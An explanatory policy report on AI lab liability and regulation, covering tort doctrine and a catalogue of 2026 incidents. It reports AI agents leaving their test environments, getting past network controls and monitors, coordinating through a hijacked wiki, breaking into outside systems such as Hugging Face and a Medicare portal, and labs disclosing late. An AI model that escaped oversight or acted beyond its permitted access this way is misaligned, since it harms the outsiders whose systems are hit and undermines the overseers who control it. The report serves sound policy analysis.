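# Whether governments should intervene when lawsuits do not deter repeated safety failures at AI labs

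## The question, the legal terms and the decision in outline

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. People and businesses that a lab harms can sue it for money, as they can sue a carmaker or a hospital. In the autumn of 2026, American politicians, lawyers and AI executives disagreed over whether the threat of these lawsuits makes the labs careful enough or the government has to control their conduct directly.

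The dispute followed a series of safety failures, meaning events in which the behavior of a lab's model or safeguards harmed users or outsiders, or could have. In the best-known case, OpenAI disclosed in July that AI agents (models that use other software to do tasks on their own) had left a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents. On 15 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety was to hold the creators liable for what they build, as Wright (2026) reported in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*.

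Two days later, in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) agreed that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but denied that this was an argument against regulation. He had made the same case at a Senate hearing in May 2023, where Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more, too slow for much of what worried him. Hawley answered that the threat alone is powerful, and asked how IBM would like to face a $100 billion suit. Both men were talking about deterrence, the effect of an expected penalty on what a firm does beforehand. The threat of a large enough penalty can change a firm's behavior years before any judgment, though it may have little effect if the penalty seems remote.

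In part of the autumn argument, the two sides were discussing different areas of law. Bessent was attacking what he called the labs' request for a liability exemption. According to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow waiver covering safety conversations between companies. That waiver would concern antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, and would not affect a victim's claim for damages. Bessent's warning fits OpenAI better, since it had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI.

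### What a civil suit is

A civil suit begins when one party, the plaintiff, files a complaint against another, the defendant. In it, the plaintiff describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks the court to order a remedy. The two sides then exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, a stage called discovery. If they do not settle, a judge or jury decides. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* states that to win, the plaintiff must show that the defendant is more likely than not responsible for the harm. According to a U.S. Courts guide for journalists, the overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, by a judge's order or by settlement, and the terms of many settlements stay private. A lab can therefore pay a victim without a court ruling on how careful it should have been.

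The plaintiff may be a person, a business, another organisation or a government body. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) lists several possible plaintiffs after a break-in by an AI agent: the company whose defences failed, its workers, customers whose data leaked, and shareholders if the company's value fell. Regulators might also sue.

### One accident and the kinds of liability

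Liability is a legal duty to pay for, or stop, harm one has caused. In the United States, most liability rules come from tort law, the law of wrongful or injurious acts, which state judges mostly developed case by case. A road accident shows how the main terms differ. A bakery's delivery van fails to stop at a crossing and hits a cyclist, who then has $30,000 in hospital bills and loses $10,000 in wages.

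Negligence is liability that depends on showing a failure to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out what a plaintiff must prove. The cyclist would have to prove that the bakery owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, say by skipping a brake service, that they suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, the cyclist must show both that the crash would not have happened without the skipped service and that the bakery could have foreseen that sort of result. If the bakery had serviced the van on schedule and the brakes had failed anyway, the claim would fail. Courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, so a shop that lost a morning's sales because the crash blocked the street would probably get nothing. That reluctance could matter to a company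 that loses only business when an AI agent disrupts its systems.

Courts interpret the question of reasonable care narrowly. In *The Case for AI Liability*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025) points out that after a road accident, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter vehicle would have been enough. He expects courts in AI cases to examine whether the lab used established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such a system at all.

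Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes, however much care it took. Under this rule the bakery owes the cyclist $40,000 even if its service record is perfect.

Product liability is a claim against the seller of a defective product, here the company that made the van. The Congressional Research Service treats it as a form of strict liability, because the cyclist need only prove that the van was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury. If a worker fitted one van's brake line badly, that is a manufacturing defect and strict liability applies. If the brakes are too weak in every van of that model, the defect is in the design. Since a 1998 restatement of the law that judges often follow, courts have weighed a design's risks against its usefulness, a test that Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes as closer to negligence.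 Harmful behaviour by an AI model looks more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect, so a plaintiff who sues a lab may end up arguing about whether it took reasonable care.

The law is also unsettled on whether an AI model counts as a product. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence. Calo thinks the law would still have some force, because negligence suits have pushed companies towards better computer security.

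Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss, which for the cyclist is the $40,000 plus something for pain and suffering. Punitive damages go beyond that loss, to punish and deter. They are for exceptional cases, for instance if the van's maker had test reports of failing brakes and kept selling the van, and constitutional and statutory limits may cap them. In an ordinary case, then, the defendant pays a successful plaintiff roughly what the accident cost.

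Damages are only one of the things that can happen to a defendant.

| Outcome | Who seeks it | What it does | In the van case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | The injured party | Moves money to the plaintiff | The bakery pays the cyclist |
| Injunction | The injured party or a government body | Orders the defendant to do something or to stop | The bakery must keep its vans off the road until a mechanic has checked them |
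| Civil penalty | A regulator or attorney general | Moves money to the state because the defendant broke a rule, even if nobody was hurt | The bakery pays a fine for missing a compulsory brake inspection |
| Criminal charge | A prosecutor | Can end in a conviction, with a fine or prison | The manager who knowingly sent out a van without brakes stands trial |

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than the civil one, and generally requires proof of a state of mind such as intent or recklessness. The state-of-mind requirement is hard to apply when an AI agent does something that nobody at the company wanted. Keith (2026) reported in *Panel* that lawyers and technologists at a Washington discussion warned against inferring that a developer had criminal intent merely because its agent had broken the law.

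### Control before harm and control after it

Unlike anything the cyclist can do, the compulsory brake inspection in the table applies to the bakery before any accident, as do driving licences and speed limits. Lawyers call such controls *ex ante* (before the fact). A suit for damages is *ex post* (after the fact), and changes what the bakery does beforehand only if the bakery expects to pay.

Weil argues for relying on liability partly because AI experts disagree widely about how large a danger is and how much companies should spend to reduce it. Officials have to settle both questions before they can write a safety rule, whereas courts can base damages on the injuries that actually occur. Weil also argues that a company has little reason to do more than a rule requires, but if it expects to pay for every injury, it has reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of.

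The opposing argument, made in Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, is that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume money can put things right afterwards, which it cannot do after a catastrophe. The essay concludes that only licences, independent tests before release and a legal power to halt an activity will do. Both arguments can be correct because they concern harms of different sizes. Weil's argument works well for a break-in that leaves a repair bill. An attack that killed thousands would lead to more claims than a company could pay, so the company would not bear the full loss.

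Private claims also differ from public enforcement. A private claim depends on a victim who has suffered a loss, can tell who caused it and thinks a suit is worth the trouble. In public enforcement, an official acts on the public's behalf and need not wait for such a person. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can proceed against unfair or deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general have similar powers under consumer-protection law. Government intervention here means a state order or control directed at a lab's conduct. Hearing private claims for damages does not count. Intervention can come before harm, as a licence does, or after it.

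### Four positions

Bessent holds that existing liability is enough. He argues that labs have every reason to be careful because they are liable for the damage they cause, and he told CNBC that they "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He also warns of regulatory capture, in which the largest labs bend new rules to their own advantage.

President Donald Trump holds that companies can police themselves. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* reports that he called a White House safety accord morally binding when six companies signed it on 29 September, and that he has argued regulation would stifle a technology in which the United States leads. The accord is a voluntary commitment, meaning a public safety promise that no court or agency can enforce as such.

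Weil thinks liability must be strengthened. He favours strict liability because it would make labs pay for all the harm they cause to people who are not their customers and so cannot take their business elsewhere. In October 2026 he was still arguing for three changes to the law, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that the government must intervene directly. In *Slippery slop* she calls on enforcers to use existing law against AI executives now, and on Congress to consider requiring testing, setting up independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies. She cites Meta's self-governance from about 2018 as a precedent for self-policing, and it seemed to her designed mainly to keep the government away.

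These positions overlap more than the argument of that autumn suggested. Khan wants lawsuits too, and the administration has threatened labs with consequences if they are slow to report incidents (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official whom Marcus quotes, notes that cars, aircraft, drugs and finance are all subject to government standards, checks, incident reporting and liability. The real disagreements are about facts, such as whether the payments labs can expect to make are large, likely and early enough to influence them, and whether officials would do any better. Hawley told the 2023 hearing that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee, though by 2026 he supported both liability and regulation. Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should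 Nail Them* welcomes sensible regulation in principle, but doubts that the current administration's appointees would improve matters and puts more trust in civil suits and state prosecutors.

### What "inadequate" means, and the order of the decision

According to the Congressional Research Service, tort law has at least three purposes: to compensate victims, to deter harmful conduct and to punish it. A legal system can do well at one and badly at another. Suppose the bakery runs a large fleet whose unserviced brakes injure ten cyclists a year, causing each $40,000 in losses, and servicing the brakes would cost $200,000 and prevent all ten injuries. If three cyclists sue and recover their full losses, the bakery pays $120,000. Those three are fully compensated, but the bakery still saves $80,000 by not servicing the brakes. The law can also deter harm without compensating a victim. Fear of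 a suit may persuade the bakery to service every van, and the one cyclist hit after a freak failure may then recover nothing because the bakery was not negligent.

For the decision about whether governments should intervene, liability is inadequate if it fails to change a lab's conduct, even if it compensates the people who sue. Compensation and deterrence differ most after a near miss, a safety failure that did little damage but could have done much more. A plaintiff who suffered almost no harm might win nominal damages of a dollar, and one who suffered none may have no right to sue. No one is left with an uncompensated loss, but the lab may have run a serious risk and have no financial reason to stop.

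A legislator or official deciding whether to intervene must make several judgments, and their order matters because an early answer can end the inquiry. If lawsuits already cost a careless lab more than it saves by being careless, the state does not need to add a further deterrent.

1. Has the lab failed repeatedly, in ways that point to its conduct and not to bad luck?
2. What is its litigation exposure, that is, everything it can expect to lose through lawsuits, counting the chance and the delay of each loss?
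3. Does that exposure outweigh what the lab gains by taking the risk?
4. Have lawsuits in fact changed what companies do? The calculation rests on estimates, and the record may contradict it.
5. Where lawsuits fall short, do voluntary commitments and the lab's own caution make up the difference?
6. Could better liability rules do so, at less cost than a new system of control?
7. If not, what should the trigger be, the condition fixed in advance whose occurrence permits or requires the state to act?
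8. Which form of intervention fits the failure, and how can the state limit the damage if it has misjudged the lab?

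## Establishing that a lab has failed repeatedly

Most of the evidence on whether a lab keeps failing comes from the lab itself. Reporters and outside researchers uncovered several of the 2026 incidents, but only the labs have the full logs of what an agent did and when staff noticed. In the incidents behind the autumn dispute, agents entered or misused other organisations' systems, mostly during tests or training. People have also sued over harm to chatbot users, but that is a separate matter.

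### OpenAI's incidents

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI found that they had taken administrator control of it. It made fixes on 5 and 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day agents were on the internet again, and a separate flaw in the same software later gave them wider access.

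From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories while looking for answers to their test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected the activity that it then traced to its own agents. In its 21 July disclosure, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's staff with detecting and stopping the intrusion on their own. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI promised after its investigation to introduce tighter network limits, alerts to staff within 30 minutes and an automatic pause for unresolved problems.

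An earlier break-in came to light only in September. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had logged the incident by 12 August but did not write to the agency until 10 September, and then used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency was also slow, as its staff took almost 36 hours to find the email and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI had sent it. The agent had read internal files and written a small test file, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quoted the deputy prime minister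 calling the impact "relatively minor". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was more concerned about the late notice.

In the spring, OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German wiki and used it as a message board. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, Reuters revealed this in early September and reported that OpenAI officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. Later that month, OpenAI confirmed activity on American government sites. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, relaying the New York Times, describes one agent that used login details it had found online to collect public Census Bureau data, and others that posted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on a forum. Outside researchers also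 attributed a failed attempt to hack an Education Department site to OpenAI, which was still investigating the attempt.

OpenAI's new controls partly failed on 20 September. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, a model in training got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. An alert sounded within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic stop did not work and the run went on for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

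### Incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's July disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during tests that staff wrongly believed had no internet connection. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and it continued after recognising that the target was real. Another model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. The third stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks escape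 attempts as they happen and alerts a person.

More cases became public in October. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that Anthropic agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. In July, a Claude model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* accuses Anthropic of hiding the tip for more than two months. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, which follows Axios, dates the discovery to late September, so Anthropic apparently did not know about the tip for most of that time. In its October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal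 evaluations.

There is much less evidence on Google. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, from the Ukrainian site bzh.life, reports in a closing paragraph that Google's Gemini model entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest incident dates to April. Meta has also said its models hacked real systems in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

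| Event (2026) | Damage to outsiders | Lab noticed | Lab gave notice | Remedy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: German wiki, spring | Thousands of unwanted posts | Before the press did | Public: September, after Reuters' report | Framework for reporting such behaviour | NDTV |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal, 18 June | Access to non-public files | By 12 August (55 days) | Agency: 10 September (84 days) | Offer of a briefing and evidence | Information Age |
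| OpenAI: Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Access to 41 servers, loss of private code and credentials | 19 July (8 days) | Hugging Face: 20 July. Public: 21 July | Network limits, faster alerts, automatic pauses | OpenAI, CyberScoop |
| OpenAI: three US agency sites, summer | No breach found | During its review after Hugging Face | Agencies: by late September | Review still under way in September | Hindustan Times |
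| OpenAI: user images, date unclear | 53 users' images on public hosting sites | Unclear | Public: 25 September | Unclear | Tom's Hardware |
| OpenAI: training run, 20 September | None known | Within 15 minutes | Public: within a week | Pause in training | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic: three organisations, from April | Loss of data and credentials, malicious code on 15 systems | 24 July (about three months) | Organisations: from 27 July. Public: 30 July | Halt to cybersecurity tests, real-time blocking | Anthropic |
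| Anthropic: visa applications, May–August | 20 false applications, none processed | Late September | October | No live internet in internal evaluations | MeriTalk, RMF24 |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police, July | One false homicide tip | Late September | More than two months after the tip | No live internet in internal evaluations | TRT Haber, RMF24 |
| Google: three companies, May | Unauthorised access, extent unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | bzh.life |

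The table omits some incidents. NDTV also mentions an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package repository, which OpenAI acknowledged only after others had reported it. In August, OpenAI's notice on third-party cyber evaluations disclosed separate incidents in tests run by outside evaluators.

### How the counting rule changes the total

The same events produce quite different totals under different rules.

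| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every event, counting each affected organisation once | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Events in which an outsider lost control of a system or of private data | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Recurrences of one cause after a claimed fix | 2 | 0 | Unclear |

The first row treats the three American agencies as three events, and the leaked images and the September training run as one event each. Splitting events further can easily inflate the totals. Anthropic's rises from 5 to 24 if every visa application counts separately, and OpenAI's rises to about 18,000 if every post on the German wiki does, based on the number of posts reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

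Public databases do not reliably show how many times a lab has failed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects press reports of AI incidents. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) covers the wiki incident, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) covers the Hugging Face incident, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) merges the two. A count of entries would therefore give three events when there were two. The AI-written summary of the first entry also wrongly dates the takeover to 2024.

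Counting only events with a victim would exclude the American agency sites, because the agents obtained nothing there that wasn't already public. It would also exclude the visa applications and the police tip, unless wasted official time counts as harm. A court would see roughly this record, since a person without a loss seldom has a claim. But the record is weak evidence of how careful the lab was, because whether an agent's trespass hurts anyone depends partly on what the agent happens to find.

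A failure that recurs after a lab claims to have fixed it is the best evidence about the lab's conduct, because the lab knew of the danger and had a chance to deal with it. Whether a failure has recurred depends on how broadly its cause is defined. OpenAI describes the July flaw as separate from the one it had just repaired, so under a narrow definition nothing recurred. But the wider problem was that its test environment let agents reach the internet, and OpenAI restarted the tests one day after its repairs, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood that the agents were communicating. If that wider problem is treated as the cause, the Hugging Face breach and the September training run were both recurrences. By the September run, detection time had fallen from eight days to 15 minutes, but the automatic stop still failed less than a month after OpenAI published its plan.

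Anthropic's record is different. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search in September found four incidents, apparently including the three from July, all in tests built by one outside partner. They look like one mistake with several victims, and no later incident with that cause has come to light. The last visa applications came in August, after Anthropic had promised better controls, but those promises were about its cybersecurity tests. Someone who defines the cause as letting models act on real websites during tests could count these applications as one recurrence.

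OpenAI meets a demanding test of repeated failure because its staff had warnings, let the activity continue, made a repair and then saw agents escape again. Anthropic was repeatedly slow to notice what its models were doing, which supports a weaker charge. There is too little public evidence to judge Google either way. Even for OpenAI, the evaluation group METR at first left open "whether this was part of a broader pattern". Congressman Greg Casar quoted those words in a letter to OpenAI, written before the company confirmed the Australian breach and before the September training run.

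### What "tens of thousands of incidents" means

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating a far larger number of incidents, in the tens of thousands. Her unnamed sources counted any occasion on which a model took a step that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents included failed as well as successful attempts, real use as well as internal tests, and some exercises in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave. Most were not known to have caused harm. Later stories with the same figure, such as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, repeat Mills's report without independently confirming it.

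The figure is plausible given how many tests the labs run. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments where escape was the only way to finish the task. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. The figure is a reason to ask how well the labs control their models, but it does not mean there were tens of thousands of break-ins, and it does not show how many attempts would have succeeded against ordinary safeguards. It also combines attempts from different labs, so it cannot show that a particular lab has failed repeatedly.

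### Severity, near misses and missing rates

Counting incidents gives the Hugging Face breach the same weight as a misplaced Census login. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the breach the most severe incident the company had found, and the damage reported elsewhere supports that. A legislator could give severe incidents more weight, but would then have to decide how to measure severity. Measuring only the damage done would give near misses almost no weight.

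Anthropic's malicious package is an example of a near miss. It ran on 15 systems before the public registry's security software removed it, so another organisation's defence kept the number down. At Hugging Face, the agents obtained credentials for production databases and administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure, but they were looking for test answers. An intruder trying to destroy data would have had the same access. It makes sense to record both the access an agent gained and the harm it did, because the access shows how well the lab's controls worked, while the harm also depends on luck.

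The labs stress that most of these models were running in tests, with safeguards removed so that staff could measure their full abilities. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under public ChatGPT's settings. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found. Both statements are good reasons not to predict public accidents from test results. They do less to excuse the labs, because Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion regardless of the agents' settings, and OpenAI chose to test a dangerous ability in an environment its agents had already escaped.

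Released products can also cause problems, though the known example is minor. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cybersecurity agency, described an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system for its user and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the change.

Comparing labs fairly also requires dividing each lab's incidents by a measure of its activity, ideally the hours its agents have run. If one lab has ten incidents in a million hours and another has four in 100,000, the second has fewer incidents but four times the rate. The rate is a better measure of how careful a lab is, but the total is a better measure of harm to the public, because a lab that doubles its agents' activity at a constant incident rate doubles the expected number of victims.

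The labs' published figures are a poor way to establish repeated failure. In July Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. In September it found four in 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the wider search covered far more records and found only one more incident. Information Age reports that OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A run may be a short exchange or days of work, so these figures can't be used to rank the two companies. A lab could also improve its apparent record by adding millions of harmless runs.

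### Why a careful lab can look worst

The number of incidents on a lab's public record depends on how many occur, what share the lab finds and what share of those it reports. Suppose one lab has ten incidents, finds nine and reports all nine, while another has thirty, finds nine and reports three. The second lab has had three times as many incidents, but its public record shows a third as many. Penalizing labs for higher public totals therefore gives them a reason to search less for incidents.

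Differences in how labs search for and disclose failures may affect the comparison between Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's three July cases are public because it reviewed 141,006 runs, and the organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Google's shorter list could reflect better controls, a narrower search or less disclosure, and outsiders cannot tell which.

The labs also decide what counts as reportable. OpenAI classified the Hugging Face case as a security incident and the wiki case as misalignment, its term for behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals or limits, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. It disclosed the first within days and kept quiet about the second. Fortune (2026) reports that the company argued the industry has no standard for disclosing unintended behaviour. The company had a point.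 Even the European code of practice it had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web notes that the wiki case fits neither category neatly.

On 16 September OpenAI published its own reporting standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six example reports. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the deadlines as six business days for cases that are ready to publish and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, have no fixed timetable. An incident with a victim is therefore likely to have no reporting deadline.

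Outside researchers provide a partial check. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports two failed hacking attempts and a good deal of aggressive probing, which the researchers found using public web archives and no non-public information. Fortune (2026) reported that another group, the Nightingale collective, had identified more sites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had acted without permission. But researchers who see only the traces left on a website often cannot tell whose agent left them. *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* (Gulf News) reports that Transluce, the research organisation that published the work by Cable and colleagues, could not establish that OpenAI was behind suspicious activity on Navy and Justice Department sites.

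The delay in giving notice has two parts. The time from event to detection reflects how well a lab monitors its agents, and the time from detection to notice reflects how promptly it reports what it finds. OpenAI took 55 days to log the Medicare breach and another 29 to tell the agency. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest intrusion but contacted the organisations three days after identifying all three. A lab that finds a problem late and reports it at once needs better monitoring. If a lab knows about a problem and chooses to wait, officials can count that delay against it without discouraging labs from looking for problems.

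### The administration's shift from warning to relief

American officials first tried to make AI companies disclose incidents by threatening them. President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI, on 4 October. Six days later, after Anthropic had disclosed the visa applications and the police tip, the task force told AI companies to report such incidents immediately. It warned that it would not tolerate late notice or inadequate repairs but named no penalty, according to RMF24. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, said on 17 October that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes an interview in which his vice chair, Scott Kupor, also wanted independent checks and suggested outside auditors.

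In November the task force's officials reportedly gave different advice, urging agencies at a White House meeting to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI firms would report serious ones. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report, relays this account from Bloomberg and credits Semafor with publishing details earlier. Bloomberg's source, an unnamed official, said agencies' existing standards for acting on such incidents might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing information.

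Each approach has a weakness. A penalty for late notice works only if officials can learn of incidents that a lab has not reported. If the deadline runs from when the lab discovers the problem, a lab can avoid the penalty by not looking for problems. If it runs from the event, Anthropic's police tip was more than two months late even though staff had only just found the event, and the rule punishes weak monitoring as well as failure to report. Relief from liability gives labs less reason to hide incidents, but its effect on safety depends on what it covers. If it protects only the act of reporting, the lab is still liable for the break-in. Shorouk News describes protection for the incident itself, which also weakens the lab's reason to prevent it.

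The advice was addressed to federal agencies, so it would not by itself stop Hugging Face or any other victim from suing for damages. If the advice works, reported incidents should rise during 2027 even if the models behave no worse, and a legislator comparing the two years will have to allow for that.

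## Working out what a lab could be made to pay

A plaintiff who sues a frontier lab has to get through six stages to collect any money: standing to sue, a duty of care, breach of that duty, causation, a loss the law compensates, and payment. If success at one stage did not affect the others, a plaintiff with a 70% chance at each would collect about 12% of the time.

Two hypothetical cases show where legal claims tend to fail. In one, an agent that a lab is testing breaks into a hosting company, which spends $400,000 on investigators and on rebuilding servers and loses $2 million in sales when nervous customers leave. In the other, a 16-year-old dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, and the parents sue its maker. The first case roughly resembles Hugging Face's situation, and the second resembles that of several families now suing OpenAI.

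### Standing and duty

The hosting company and the parents both have standing, the right to bring a claim, because they have suffered losses of their own. The hosting company's customers would find it harder to sue if the agent had copied their data but nobody had misused it.

A duty of care is an obligation to be careful about the safety of a particular person or group. The parents can argue that the lab owed their child this duty because it offered the child its chatbot. That argument is harder to make when a user injures someone else, and two groups of suits against OpenAI will test it.

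The stronger group of lawsuits concerns Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's account for gun violence eight months earlier. OpenAI closed the account without telling the police, and the shooter opened another. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that its public-relations side overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. Field's *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (2026) reports that the company told the court in November that psychotherapists' duty to warn of a patient's credible threats should not extend to it.

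Other plaintiffs are suing OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The Canadian plaintiffs can answer that argument by pointing to the flagged account. If they win because of that account, a lab that reviews dangerous conversations will be more exposed to lawsuits than one that doesn't, unless courts also treat a failure to review them as careless.

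The hosting company has never dealt with the lab. Eastland reports that few precedents settle who pays for damage done by rogue agents or how careful their developers must be. The company would argue that a break-in is an obvious danger when a lab tests its models' hacking skills. A plaintiff in Hugging Face's position could add that OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet weeks earlier.

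### Breach, and whether a chatbot is a product

To prove breach, a plaintiff must show what a careful lab would have done differently. Calo told Axios that plaintiffs would need to find negligence in a lab's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. That is difficult while the industry is still working out which safety practices are reasonable.

Some lawyers get round the problem by using a lab's own documents. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medication. OpenAI has withdrawn the model she used. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the parents' complaint cites the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Under those rules, users cannot override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted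 text, but the guidance on medical advice has less authority. The family argues that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed. This is good evidence that OpenAI could set firm limits, but weaker evidence that a careful company would have set this one, since a ban on all medication advice would also stop many harmless answers.

Another route is negligence *per se*, in which violating a safety statute substitutes for other proof of carelessness. Four of the first eight death and injury suits that plaintiffs asked a California court to coordinate rely on the state's law against deliberately aiding suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The word "deliberately" is a problem for them, since no employee wanted these deaths. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, treat the design as the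 deliberate act, alleging that OpenAI built ChatGPT in a way that aided and encouraged suicide, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

A plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness if the court accepts that a chatbot is a defective product. The family of Adam Raine, who died at 16, argues that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law-journal article. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a "software based service", according to court filings quoted in National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If judges accept that description, the product claims will probably fail, so plaintiffs also plead negligence. The claims in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) begin with strict liability for defective design and failure to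 warn, then repeat both as negligence.

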